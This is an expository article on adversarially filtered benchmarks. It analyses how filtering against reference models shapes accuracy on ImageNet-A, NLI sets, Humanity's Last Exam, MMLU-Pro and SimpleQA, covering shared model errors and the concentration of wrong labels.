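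| Accuracy on the pool | Filtered accuracy | If models were ordered |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1% | 0% |
| 60% | 3% | 0% |
| 70% | 10% | 0% |
| 80% | 25% | 0% |
| 90% | 54% | 50% |
| 95% | 76% | 75% |

The dominance probability behind these figures is 5% at 80% and 2% at 70%, in line with what Mania and Sra measured. The sharp corner has become a gradual bend, and the curve almost meets the ordered line well above the reference network's accuracy.

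The bend nearly disappears on probit axes. The slope is about 2.0 at the left end of the table and 1.6 at the right, so the points lie close to a single steep line. Plain filtering with nearly ordered models would therefore produce an obvious bend on linear axes but not on probit axes.

Taori and colleagues found a knee on ImageNet-A even though they used logit axes, so something other than the axis scaling must keep the left side of their curve flat. Guessing is a likely cause. As networks get weaker, their accuracy levels off near chance (0.5%) instead of continuing to fall along the line.

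## Shared mistakes and the penalty on models like the reference

ImageNet-A was hard for almost every network of its time, including networks with very different designs. If models made mistakes independently, a filtered test set like this would be hard only for its reference model. For text test sets, the results depend more on which reference model the designers choose.

### ImageNet-A and networks outside the filter

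Hendrycks and colleagues tested more than two dozen networks on ImageNet-A, none of which they had used to filter the images. Classifiers usually reach at least 90% accuracy on ordinary photographs of the same 200 categories.

| Network | ImageNet-A accuracy |
|---|---|
| AlexNet (2012) | 1.77% |
| ResNet-18 (shallower than ResNet-50) | 1.15% |
| DenseNet-121 | 2.16% |
| ResNet-50, newly trained | 2.17% |
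| ResNet-50, first trained to recognise scenes | 1.56% |
| Res2Net-50 | 14.6% |
| DeiT-tiny | 7.25% |
| DeiT-small | 19.0% |
| DeiT-base | 28.2% |

We can learn little about shared mistakes from AlexNet's score, because such a weak network would do badly on any set of hard photographs. DenseNet-121 is more informative because it has a different design from ResNet-50 but almost the same accuracy on ImageNet. It does no better on ImageNet-A than a newly trained ResNet-50.

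Hendrycks and colleagues also tried to make a ResNet-50 fail on different images by training it on Places365, a collection of scene photographs, before training it on ImageNet. Earlier research had suggested that networks trained on scenes learn more detectors for objects and fewer for textures. This network's accuracy was even lower, at 1.56%.

ImageNet-A may be especially hard for ResNets. ResNet-18 is much more accurate than AlexNet on ImageNet, but on ImageNet-A it gets about 86 of the 7,500 images right and AlexNet gets about 133. That gap is larger than sampling error would normally produce. ResNet-18 probably does worse because it shares more of its mistakes with the ResNet-50s used to filter the test set.

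DeiT is a family of vision transformers, networks that divide an image into patches and learn which patches to relate to each other. Most earlier image networks use convolutions, which scan the image for small local patterns. The transformers lose less accuracy than these older networks, but even DeiT-base misclassifies more than 70% of the images.

The DeiT models' design may not fully explain their better scores on ImageNet-A. DeiT-small and DeiT-base are more accurate than ResNet-50 on ImageNet, so they should benefit from the faster rise in ImageNet-A accuracy above the knee. DeiT's training also uses Mixup, which blends pairs of training images, and Mixup alone raised a ResNet-50 from 2.2% to 6.6% on ImageNet-A. DeiT-tiny is less accurate than ResNet-50 on ImageNet but still scores 7.25% on ImageNet-A, so its mistakes must overlap less with the reference model's.

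Hendrycks and colleagues did not assume this transfer would occur, because text filters had given a different result. They cite *PIQA* (2019), a test of common sense about physical objects, on which BERT's errors did not reliably transfer to GPT-1, a weaker language model. The text filter was also less strict, so this contrast doesn't show that language models share fewer mistakes than image networks.

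### Eighteen reference models on the same text data

ImageNet-A and PIQA differ in task, models and filter, whereas Phang and colleagues changed only the reference model. They used AFLite, which removes the examples that simple classifiers predict most reliably, to filter the evaluation sets of two natural language inference tasks (MNLI and SNLI) and two multiple-choice commonsense tasks (Cosmos QA and SocialIQA).

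They used 18 language models both as reference models and as models to test. The weakest was a MiniBERTa, a small model that scored 60.2% on the full MNLI set, and the strongest was a large DeBERTa, which scored 90.8%. They filtered with copies of the models trained on a small part of the training data, and tested separate copies trained on all of it. They repeated the training and filtering with different random seeds and averaged the results.

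#### Lower scores and unstable rankings

Filtering with a stronger reference model generally made the test sets harder for all the models. Most models scored 80 to 90% on the full MNLI set. After filtering with the strongest DeBERTa, none scored above 45%, compared with 33% for chance. The drop was smaller on Cosmos QA and SocialIQA, where most models stayed far above chance. Phang and colleagues suggest that these tasks were still difficult for the reference models, so the simple classifiers could identify fewer easy examples.

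The weakest models were a mild exception, with scores that rose slightly on three of the four tasks as the reference model became stronger. This may be because weak models rely on rules of thumb, such as assuming that two sentences that share many words agree. Filtering against a weak reference model leaves examples on which those rules fail, and other weak models fail on them too. A stronger reference model gets many of these examples right, so the filter removes them.

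The ranking of the models also changed with the reference model, especially on MNLI and SNLI. On the other two tasks, stronger models still tended to rank higher, but the exact order varied.

Phang and colleagues suggest that filtered sets may be unreliable for comparing models, or that the rankings may change at random because so many of the remaining examples are too hard for any of the models. On MNLI and SNLI, all 18 models scored between about 35 and 45% under the strongest filters, so neighbouring models were an average of 0.6 points apart. If 1,000 examples survived a filter, the margin of sampling error on each score would be about 3 points, and much of the ranking would be due to chance.

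When models were tested on a set filtered with their own pretrained base (the same underlying language model before training on the task), all but the weakest fell several places in the ranking, and none rose. Chance can't easily explain this, since random reordering would have moved some of the middle-ranked models up. The tested copy and the filtering copy were also trained separately, so the penalty can't come only from the bad luck of one training run. Models that share a base seem to have lasting weaknesses in common.

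Phang and colleagues therefore advise against judging a filtered set's difficulty by the score of its own reference model. They suggest that combining several reference models might spread the penalty and make the rankings more stable. Their 18 models date from 2018 to 2021 and have at most 1.5 billion parameters, so the penalty may differ in size for current models.

#### Disagreement about the labels

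Five people labeled each evaluation example in MNLI and SNLI, and an example counted only if at least three of them agreed. Phang and colleagues used these individual labels to measure how contentious the surviving examples were.

| Reference model | Average agreement, MNLI | Average agreement, SNLI |
|---|---|---|
| None (full set) | 88.5% | 88.1% |
| MiniBERTa (weakest) | 87.2% | 85.8% |
| BERT-Large | 79.8% | 77.8% |
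| RoBERTa-Large | 75.4% | 75.0% |
| DeBERTa (strongest) | 73.2% | 73.2% |

Because every example has at least 60% agreement, a fall from 88% to 73% is large. On average, about 3.7 of the five people agreed instead of 4.4. Agreement on the examples removed in the first round was about 90% for every reference model used.

Contentious labels account for only part of the difficulty. On the hardest MNLI set, a typical labeller would match the official answer about 73% of the time, or slightly less because each person's own label counted towards the majority. The best model scored no more than 45% on that set.

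Phang and colleagues could not tell whether people disagreed because the examples were difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled. They note that such examples can still be useful for testing whether a model can predict how people's answers divide, which requires more than a single official label. Using several reference models would not keep contentious examples out of the test set, because the filter selected them with every reference model.

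### How a score can fall below chance

A model that guesses at random on a three-way task should score about 33%. To score much lower, it must systematically choose wrong answers. This can happen on a filtered set because the reference model answered every remaining example incorrectly, and a similar model tends to choose the same wrong answers.

Suppose there are c possible answers and a model repeats the reference model's wrong answer on a share s of the surviving examples. If its other answers are spread evenly over the remaining options, then

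filtered accuracy = (1 − s) / (c − 1)

This is below chance whenever s is greater than 1/c. With three options, a model that repeats half of the wrong answers scores 25%.

Adversarial NLI shows the effect in its RoBERTa reference models, which scored 19.3% and 20.4% on the rounds written against them. Several copies had shared the role of reference model, so these scores did not have to be zero. By the formula, a tested copy repeated the wrong label on about 60% of the examples, or more if its other answers were right more than half the time. Nie and colleagues conclude that the writers had found weaknesses of this class of model, not just of a single copy.

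Phang and colleagues found the same pattern with a RoBERTa-Large that had never trained on Adversarial NLI. On rounds 2 and 3, it scored markedly below chance, while most other models scored at about chance. The other models apparently repeated RoBERTa's mistakes less often, but they couldn't find the right answers either. So the examples were hard for nearly all the models, with an extra penalty for RoBERTa. The evidence for a penalty on AdversarialQA was similar but weaker. Scores fell for all models as the reference model became stronger, and nearly all still gave exactly the right answer more than 10% of the time.

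These RoBERTa models score below chance only on examples that people selected because RoBERTa was wrong. The same models score about 91% on MNLI, so their below-chance score doesn't mean that guessing would work better on the task in general.

Chance accuracy on ImageNet-A is 0.5%, so a model cannot score far below it. One ResNet-50 with an added component for estimating its own confidence scored 0.35%, which is only about 11 fewer correct images than expected from guessing.

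### Do current language models make the same mistakes?

The models that Phang and colleagues compared were small, and most had similar designs. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied over 350 newer models on multiple-choice questions. For each pair of models, it measured how often the two chose the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong.

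On one public leaderboard, the average was 60%, compared with 33% for random choices among the wrong answers. On another, where most questions had ten options, it was 42%, compared with 13%. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports 87% for the failing models on its legal questions.

Kim and colleagues also estimated what makes two models agree on wrong answers:

| Difference between pairs | First leaderboard | Second leaderboard |
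|---|---|---|
| Same company | +2.2 points | +6.6 points |
| Same underlying architecture | Not available | +7.6 points |
| Both models one standard deviation more accurate than average | +13.5 points | +5.0 points |

The last row is the sum of the separate estimates for the two models' accuracies. On the first leaderboard, accuracy mattered far more than having the same developer. Mistakes in the answer key could contribute to this, because accurate models would agree on the correct answer even where the key marks it wrong.

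Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes, using a measure that adjusts for accuracy. The adjustment matters because two independent models with 90% accuracy would both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions by chance. They compared each of 130 models only with models of similar accuracy from other developers, and the more accurate groups still had more similar mistakes. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so difficulty did not seem to explain the trend.

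#### From correlation to filtered accuracy

Agreement on wrong answers helps explain scores below chance, but it doesn't measure how often one model is right where another is wrong. The correlation between two models' errors takes this into account. It is 0 if the models fail independently and 1 if they fail on exactly the same questions.

For two models with the same accuracy a and error correlation ρ, the effect of a plain filter follows in three steps:

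1. Both models are wrong on a share (1 − a)² + ρa(1 − a) of the questions. The first term is the overlap expected by chance, and the second is the extra overlap from correlation.
2. Dividing by 1 − a, the share that the filter keeps, gives the other model's error rate on the filtered set, which is (1 − a) + ρa.
3. Its filtered accuracy is therefore a(1 − ρ).

The same relationship converts the earlier results for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet into correlations of about 0.77 for a retrained copy, 0.70 for DenseNet-121 and 0.37 for the image-text model ALIGN.

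Three studies report average error correlations for language models. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, compared 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models on MNLI questions, each labeled by 100 people. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, used simple classifiers to judge whether false claims were true from the internal activity of 15 models with public weights, so this study's figures don't describe the models' written answers.

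| Study | Same developer | Different developers |
|---|---|---|
| Chen, mixed questions | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Chen, harder questions (MMLU-Pro) | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Kohli, MNLI | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| Gorbett and colleagues, internal activity | 0.36 | 0.26 |

Models from different developers are much less alike than DenseNet-121 and ResNet-50 were. Their correlations are closer to that between ALIGN and ResNet-50.

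Suppose the reference model and another model both have 80% accuracy. With Chen's correlations, a plain filter would lower the other model's score to 43–50% if it came from a different developer and to 38–48% if it came from the same one. Sharing a developer would lower the score by about 2 to 5 points, compared with at least 30 points for the filter itself. These figures are rough because the averages include models with unequal accuracies and a stricter filter would lower the scores further.

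The penalty should be larger for models with the same pretrained base. Kim and colleagues found that two Llama models, one of which adds image processing to a related text model, gave the same answer on 97% of the questions they both got wrong.

A developer's name is also a poor guide to which models share mistakes. The three most correlated pairs in Kohli's study each came from different companies. The correlation was 0.60 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.59 for Claude and GPT-4o, but only 0.44 for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. Kohli's figures make it possible to calculate the effect of a filter that keeps only the questions GPT-4o got wrong:

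| Model | All questions | Questions GPT-4o got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68% | 31% |
| GPT-4o mini | 64% | 36% |

The filter would reverse the order of Claude and GPT-4o mini and push Claude slightly below chance, even though GPT-4o mini comes from the same developer as the reference model. The reversal depends on only about 17 of the 354 remaining questions.

Ambiguous questions explain only part of these correlations. On questions where at least 80% of people agreed, Kohli's results still imply an average correlation of about 0.30. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the overall average from 0.39 to 0.46.

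Filters that also remove near misses may select even more shared mistakes. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that GPT-4.1 and Claude models were usually confident in the wrong answers they shared on difficult science questions. But its sample was very small, and one comparison used only 12 questions.

#### Questions that every model gets wrong

The average correlation between pairs of models doesn't determine how many questions are too hard for a whole group. Chen measured that number directly for 67 models on MATH-500, a set of competition math problems. The best model failed 16.4% of the problems, and all 67 failed 5.2%. If the best model were the reference model, about a third of the problems left after filtering would be ones that all 67 failed. This estimate is uncertain because it depends on only 17 problems.

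The format of the questions strongly affects how many of them every model fails. Chen gave models the same 79 science questions with and without a list of possible answers. Every model failed on the same ten questions without the list, but each question got a correct answer from at least one model with it. In a large group of models, some will choose the right option by luck, so it is rare for all of them to fail on a multiple-choice question. The same filter could therefore leave many more questions that every model fails if models had to write their own answers.

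## What kinds of example survive the filter

Two models may fail on the same photograph because the object in it is hard to recognise, or because its label is wrong and the right answer doesn't count. The filter keeps the photograph in both cases. An example can defeat the reference model for at least five reasons:

- The object has an unusual pose or appears in an unusual scene.
- Something in the background suggests a different category.
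- The object is too small or too far from the centre for the network to pick it out.
- The label is ambiguous, for example because the picture shows two objects.
- The label is wrong.

A better model can learn to handle odd scenes, distracting backgrounds and small objects. But ambiguous and wrong labels are faults in the test, and even a better model can match them only by luck or by learning the same faults.

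### The mistakes that ImageNet-A's creators noticed

Hendrycks and colleagues looked through tens of thousands of candidate photographs while they built ImageNet-A, and they describe three patterns in the networks' mistakes.

Networks often applied a category too broadly, predicting "tricycle" for bicycles and even circles, and "digital clock" for keyboards and calculators. They also seemed to rely too heavily on colour and texture, particularly in pictures of dragonflies. They associated categories with their usual backgrounds because training on ImageNet links a label to the whole image. For example, they predicted "shovel" when they saw snow, "nail" when they saw wood, and "white-headed capuchin", a kind of monkey, when they saw a leafy branch.

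Some answers were also erratic. In different pictures of a swimming alligator, networks identified it as a cliff, a lynx and a fox squirrel.

These impressions come from looking at failures, so they can't establish causes. If a network calls a snowy photograph "shovel", the snow may be responsible, but checking this requires removing the snow and testing the network again.

### Removing the background

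In *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2021) noticed that red foxes took up much less of the picture in ImageNet-A than in ImageNet, and that some stingrays were on the shore instead of in water. They then mapped which parts of 100 random ImageNet-A images had most influenced a network's answers. In about 70% of the network's mistakes, those parts did not overlap the object at all.

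Li and colleagues reduced the influence of the background in two ways. First, they used object detectors, which find regions likely to contain an object and classify each region separately. They trained the detectors on ImageNet photographs that came with a box drawn around an object, and took the category with the highest confidence as the answer. Second, they had ten volunteers crop the ImageNet-A photographs by hand. The detectors used larger images than most of the ordinary classifiers, so Li and colleagues also tested those classifiers on larger images.

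| Network | ImageNet-A | Larger images | Object detection | Cropped by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.0% | 3.9% | 10.2% | 25.2% |
| ResNeXt-101 | 5.9% | 7.4% | 22.3% | 34.8% |
| SE-ResNeXt-101 | 14.2% | 15.3% | 22.2% | 38.0% |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 38.1% | Already large | 45.7% | 49.3% |

ResNet-50's gain may overstate the benefit of cropping, because the filter forced its score to zero on the original photographs and almost any change to them would have raised it. But ResNeXt-101, whose score the filter did not force to zero, gained 29 points from cropping, more than ResNet-50 did.

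Cropping also enlarges the object, because the network receives a picture of the same size as before. To separate the two effects, Li and colleagues gave ResNet-50 the cropped objects at roughly their original size. ResNet-50 scored 16.9% on these, compared with 25.2% on the enlarged crops. By this measure, removing the background accounts for about two thirds of the gain and enlarging the object for the rest. The background's share may be larger, because some of the unenlarged crops were only 14 pixels wide and ResNet-50 had not trained on such small pictures.

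They also found that the object was small in 41% of the cropped photographs, with its longer side at most a quarter of the length of the picture's side.

#### What remains without the background

The background and the object's size don't explain all the errors. The best network in the study, a version of EfficientNet-B7 with extra training on artificially altered images, scored 44.7% on ImageNet-A and only 59.6% on the hand-cropped photographs, where the object filled most of the picture.

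To study these remaining failures, Li and colleagues made ImageNet-A-Plus, a set of 3,286 images. They left out photographs with very small objects, trimmed the backgrounds of the others, and removed every image in which ResNet-50 could recognise the cropped object. The same EfficientNet-B7 scored 49.6%. Two people who had practised on ordinary ImageNet photographs scored 79.5% and 76.7% on a sample of 600.

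People are still much better than these networks at recognising objects with unusual shapes, poses or lighting. The size of the gap is less certain, because Li and colleagues filtered the images with a ResNet-50 for a second time, which penalises similar networks but not people. They also excluded two of their four volunteers for scoring below 90% on ordinary photographs. The remaining two both failed on 47 of the 600 images, and the networks also did worst on the images people found hardest.

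### Zooming in

In *ImageNet-Hard*, Taesiri, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) tested whether a network that fails on a photograph could recognise the same object in a better-framed version. They resized each photograph to 36 sizes and cropped each resized copy at nine positions, which gave 324 versions. They counted a photograph as solved if the network was right on at least one version. They then repeated the count using only the 36 most useful versions.

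| Network | Standard crop of ImageNet-A | Right on at least one of 36 | Right on at least one of 324 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 1.8% | 31.4% | 42.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.2% | 55.7% | 66.7% |
| ViT-B/32, a vision transformer | 9.6% | 68.4% | 78.0% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, an image-text model | 71.3% | 97.2% | 98.5% |

Luck alone could produce high accuracy here. A program guessing at random among 200 categories would be right at least once in 324 tries on about 80% of the photographs, but in 36 tries on only about 17%. ResNet-50's 55.7% in 36 tries is therefore much stronger evidence that framing matters. The figure is still optimistic, because Taesiri and colleagues chose the 36 versions after seeing which ones worked, and because it assumes that somebody who knows the right answer picks the best version of each photograph.

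A simpler test that doesn't require such knowledge is to enlarge every photograph and keep only its centre. This raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 0.1% to 14.6%. The accuracy of the vision transformer, which was not used in the filtering, rose from 9.6% to 24.7%.

This works because the objects in ImageNet-A are often small but rarely off-centre. Networks solved about 25 percentage points more of the photographs when the crops were centred than when they were at the worst of the other eight positions. On ImageNet, the difference was only a few points.

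Enlarging the centre of the image improved the accuracy of every network trained on ImageNet, but not of CLIP. Taesiri and colleagues suggest that CLIP needs some background to recognise an object. Small objects in large scenes are therefore a problem for a particular kind of network, and a photograph that is hard for ResNet-50 for this reason may be easy for an image-text model such as CLIP.

### Sorting the errors by type

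Peychev and colleagues wrote a program that assigns each error to a type and ran it on hundreds of models. One type is confusion between similar categories, such as a French horn and a cornet. Another is a spurious correlation, in which the model predicts something that often accompanies the true object but isn't in the picture, such as skis in a photograph of a ski mask. If an error fits several types, the program assigns the least serious one. The table shows the largest shares they found for any model.

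| Share of errors | ImageNet | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|
| Similar categories (animals and plants) | 88% | 47% |
| Spurious correlations (manufactured objects) | 15% | 6.2% |
| Explained by any type | 85% | About 50% |

Confusion between similar categories is rarer on ImageNet-A partly because its categories are easier to tell apart. The low figure for spurious correlations is more surprising, given how much removing the background helped.

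The program defines spurious correlations narrowly, however. It counts an error as one only if the true category and the prediction form one of 1,019 pairs that Peychev and colleagues listed as appearing together in ImageNet photographs. If a network labels a photograph of a lizard on a wooden fence "nail", the wood probably caused the error, but the program would count it only if lizards and nails were a listed pair. The 6.2% figure therefore doesn't contradict the cropping experiments.

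The unexplained half may also have ordinary causes. The program has no type for small objects, and Peychev and colleagues left out the type for unusual-looking objects because nobody had marked such objects in ImageNet-A.

Filtering also makes spurious cues misleading. Suppose a network recognises shovels by the snow around them. The filter deletes the snowy shovels, which the network gets right, and keeps the shovels on grass. It also keeps snowy photographs of other objects that the network mistakes for shovels. A network that uses snow as a clue will therefore do worse on the filtered set than it would if snow were uninformative.

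### How filtering concentrates wrong labels

Wrong labels that are rare in the candidate pool can be common in the filtered set. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 examples in a pool (1%) have wrong labels, and the reference model's answer never matches a wrong label. All 100 then count as failures and survive the filter.

If the reference model is right on 90% of the 9,900 correctly labelled examples, it fails on 990 of them. The filtered set then has 1,090 examples, of which 100, or about 9%, have wrong labels. If the model is right on 98%, it fails on only 198, and the same 100 wrongly labelled examples make up about 34% of a filtered set of 298.

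In general, let w be the share of wrong labels in the pool and a the reference model's accuracy on correctly labelled examples. Then

share of wrong labels after filtering = w / (w + (1 − w)(1 − a))

| Reference model's accuracy | 1% wrong in the pool | 5% wrong in the pool |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2% | 10% |
| 90% | 9% | 34% |
| 98% | 34% | 72% |
| 99.5% | 67% | 91% |

Half of the filtered set is mislabeled when the reference model's true error rate is about equal to the share of wrong labels in the pool. Designers choose stronger reference models to make a test harder, but once the model's error rate falls below that share, most of the examples they collect are mislabeled.

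Wrong labels also limit the score a model can get by answering correctly. If 34% of the labels are wrong, a model that always gives the true answer scores only 66%. A model that has learned the labelers' errors could score higher.

The calculation assumes that the reference model never matches a wrong label, which is too pessimistic when models have learned the labellers' habits or get many attempts at each image. CLIP was tested on 324 versions of each ImageNet photograph, and it failed on every version for only 3.2% of the photographs. Earlier research found that 5.8% of the labels were wrong, so CLIP must have matched some of the wrong labels.

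Text filters appear to concentrate doubtful labels too, since people agreed less about the examples that survived AFLite.

### What human review can repair

After filtering, reviewers can correct wrong labels or remove the mislabeled examples. In the example with 34% wrong labels, if reviewers removed 80 of the 100 mislabeled examples and nothing else, the share would fall to about 9%. But even if every label were correct, the set would still consist of examples that one model failed on.

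Human review works best when a person can see the right answer. After graduate students checked ImageNet-A by hand, Li and colleagues' volunteers rejected only 127 of its 7,500 photographs, or 1.7%. One rejected photograph showed both a pug and a basketball, and another was labeled "ambulance" but contained no ambulance.

ImageNet-Hard needed much more repair. Taesiri and colleagues built it from images in existing test sets, keeping those on which CLIP ViT-L/14 failed at all 324 zooms. This makes CLIP a very strong reference model, so the arithmetic predicts many wrong labels. The filter left 13,925 images, which the team cleaned in three steps:

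1. They removed 295 images that were obviously unusable, such as a completely black one labelled "great white shark".
2. They flagged 3,133 images as ambiguous. Three students checked all of these and 38 others checked samples, and their votes removed 2,280.
3. They removed 370 images from categories that are almost identical, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses".

They estimated that 14.7% of the remaining 10,980 images still had label problems. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026), a later audit, tested 103 models and found that 42 to 48% of the errors made by the five most accurate ones were on images flagged as mislabelled. Nearly half of the apparent room for improvement on ImageNet-Hard may therefore be unreachable.

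Filtering existing datasets also carries their mistakes into new tests. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) found that errors in the answer key of MMLU-Pro, a widely used set of exam questions, reappeared in later benchmarks because their designers treated the original answers as correct.

#### The disputed answers in Humanity's Last Exam

Review is much harder when only a few specialists can judge an answer. Humanity's Last Exam contains 2,500 expert-written questions for language models. Its organisers accepted only questions that several leading models had failed. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and their contributors (2026) acknowledge, in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, that the organisers did not expect reviewers to verify the full accuracy of each solution.

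In 2025 FutureHouse, an organisation that builds AI tools for research, compared the chemistry and biology answers in Humanity's Last Exam with the published literature. It concluded that about 29% were wrong or misleading, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. FutureHouse also released a smaller set of questions that it had checked.

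The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI dispute the number. In their own review of biology, chemistry and health questions, experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers. Much of the difference comes from how many reviewers must disagree before a question counts as faulty. When one was enough, the figure rose to 25%. They argue that one reviewer may not know of an old paper that supports the answer, and that some questions ask only for the most plausible of the listed options. For the whole exam, they estimate a disagreement rate of 15.4%, based on a sample of 200 questions.

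Requiring several reviewers and hearing the author's defence prevents some false alarms, but reviewers can still disagree with a correct answer, so none of these percentages is a direct count of wrong answers. Even the lower estimates are large for a test on which the organisers' best model scored 25%.

#### A corrected version

In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) re-examined all 2,500 questions using outside experts, repeated attempts by language models and a final decision by their own specialists. They approved 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and marked 689 as uncertain. Some revisions changed only the explanation, which doesn't affect scores, and "uncertain" means that the reviewers couldn't settle the matter, so these counts don't mean that three quarters of the answers were wrong.

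One faulty question was about speculative decoding, in which a draft model proposes words and a target model accepts or rejects them. The task was to say how often the target accepts the proposals when both are the same model. The official answer was less than 100% of the time, because of small rounding differences in the hardware, but in theory the answer is exactly 100%. A model that worked out the theoretical answer would have been marked wrong, which would have helped the question pass the filter.

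The next table shows how some of the models did before and after the corrections. The two columns on the right cover only questions whose wording or answer changed.

| Model | All, original | All, corrected | Changed only, original | Changed only, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
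| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |

On the changed questions, GPT-5.2 rose from third to first among these four models, and the gap between DeepSeek-V3.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 shrank from 12 points to less than 3. The wrong answers had made some models look much further apart than they were.

These gains may be somewhat too large. Zhai and colleagues used language models' answers as evidence when looking for faults, so they were more likely to notice a wrong answer if the models agreed on a different one, and may have missed errors that the models shared. Human experts made the final decisions, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

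The results also varied by subject. Among biology and medicine questions that failed the first check, the reviewers judged 38% of the answers wrong and few uncertain. In physics, engineering and the humanities, they were uncertain about most of the answers. More reviewers might settle some of these, but others depend on unstated conventions or unresolved disputes among experts.

On questions with written answers, an automatic grader can reject a correct formula because it is in an unfamiliar form. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) separates these grading errors from faulty questions and from a model's real mistakes. A filter that relies on such a grader would also keep the misgraded questions.

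### What "hard" means on a filtered set

A "hard" example is one that a particular reference model got wrong, and the accuracy score doesn't distinguish between the possible reasons for the error. ResNet-50 gained more than 14 points on ImageNet-A when researchers enlarged the centre of each photograph, although the network had not changed. Another network could gain the same 14 points by learning to recognise animals in strange poses or to ignore misleading backgrounds. Researchers can tell these improvements apart only by changing one feature of the examples at a time, as in the cropping and zooming experiments, or by recording why each example is difficult before they compare models.

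## Benchmarks filtered against panels of language models

Designers of recent language model tests often use several reference models instead of one. A panel filter drops a question when at least a set number of these models answer it correctly. SimpleQA, MMLU-Pro and Humanity's Last Exam used such rules, and people often cite their scores as evidence of how fast language models are improving.

### An example with four models

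Suppose four models answer six candidate questions, and the filter drops any question that at least two of them get right.

| Question | A | B | C | D | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong | Kept |
| 2 | right | wrong | wrong | wrong | Kept |
| 3 | wrong | right | wrong | wrong | Kept |
| 4 | right | wrong | right | wrong | Dropped |
| 5 | wrong | right | right | wrong | Dropped |
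| 6 | right | right | right | right | Dropped |

Models A, B and C each answered three of the six questions correctly. On the three questions left after filtering, A and B each score 33% but C scores zero, because A or B also solved each question that C got right. Unlike a single reference model, a panel member can still get credit under this rule, but only for questions that no other member solved.

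Exactly one of the other three models solved each of questions 3 and 4, so A's answers determine whether the filter keeps them. It keeps question 3, which A got wrong, and drops question 4, which A got right. Suppose an outside model, E, replaces A on the panel and gets question 3 right and question 4 wrong. The filter then drops question 3 and keeps question 4, so A's score rises from 33% to 67%.

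Li's proof that a model can't gain from its own vote rests on a formula for this change:

A's score when E votes − A's score when A votes = (e × s + l × (1 − s)) / n

Here s is A's score when E votes, and n is the number of questions that remain when A votes. Of the questions, e remain only if A votes, and A gets all of them wrong; l remain only if E votes, and A gets all of them right. Neither term can be negative, so A never scores higher when it votes than when E votes. In the example, e and l are both 1, s is 2/3 and n is 3, so the difference is 1/3.

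The proof requires that the same answers decide the vote and count towards the score. If A answers again, it may get question 3 right, and the formula no longer determines the direction of the change.

### The rules in three current tests

| Test | Date | Panel | A question stays if |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | June 2024 | Eight small models with public weights | At most four are right |
| SimpleQA | November 2024 | Four OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4 | At least one is wrong |
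| Humanity's Last Exam | January 2025 | GPT-4o, o1, o1-preview, o1-mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | All are wrong, or all but one if it is multiple-choice |

#### MMLU-Pro

MMLU is a large set of four-option exam questions on which the leading models of 2024 all scored close to 90%. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) made a harder version, *MMLU-Pro*, and began by removing the questions that more than four of eight models answered correctly. The eight models, all much weaker than the best of the time, were four versions of Llama 2, two of Yi-6B, and one each of Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B.

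The filter removed 5,886 of 13,937 questions, or 42%. It removed 60% of the business questions but only 16% of the mathematics questions, so it changed the mix of subjects. Wang and colleagues then added new science questions, used GPT-4-Turbo to increase the number of answer options from four to as many as ten, and had experts review the results. The finished test has 12,032 questions.

With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4o scored 88.7% on MMLU and 72.6% on MMLU-Pro. Its lead over GPT-4-Turbo grew from 2.2 points on MMLU to 8.9 on MMLU-Pro. The filter explains only part of that growth. Even if GPT-4o's whole lead had come from the 58% of MMLU questions that survived the filter, removing the others would have increased it to only about 3.8 points. The extra answer options and new questions probably account for most of the remaining growth.

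#### SimpleQA

SimpleQA contains 4,326 short factual questions, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010. In *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) describe how paid writers composed each question and then looked at answers from four OpenAI models. If all four answers were right, the writer had to write a new question. Late in the process, the team replaced one of the GPT-4 models with the weaker GPT-3.5, which allowed easier questions into the set.

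This rule is the least strict of the three, since a question can stay even if three of the four models answer it correctly. GPT-4o scored 38.2% on the finished test, and o1-preview scored 42.7%.

Wei and colleagues also tested Anthropic's Claude models to check that the questions weren't hard only for OpenAI's models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 28.9% correctly, so the questions were hard for it too. But it declined to answer 35%, while GPT-4o declined only 1%. On the questions they attempted, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right 44.5% of the time and GPT-4o 38.0%. The comparison therefore rules out a very large penalty on OpenAI's models, but a modest one is still possible.

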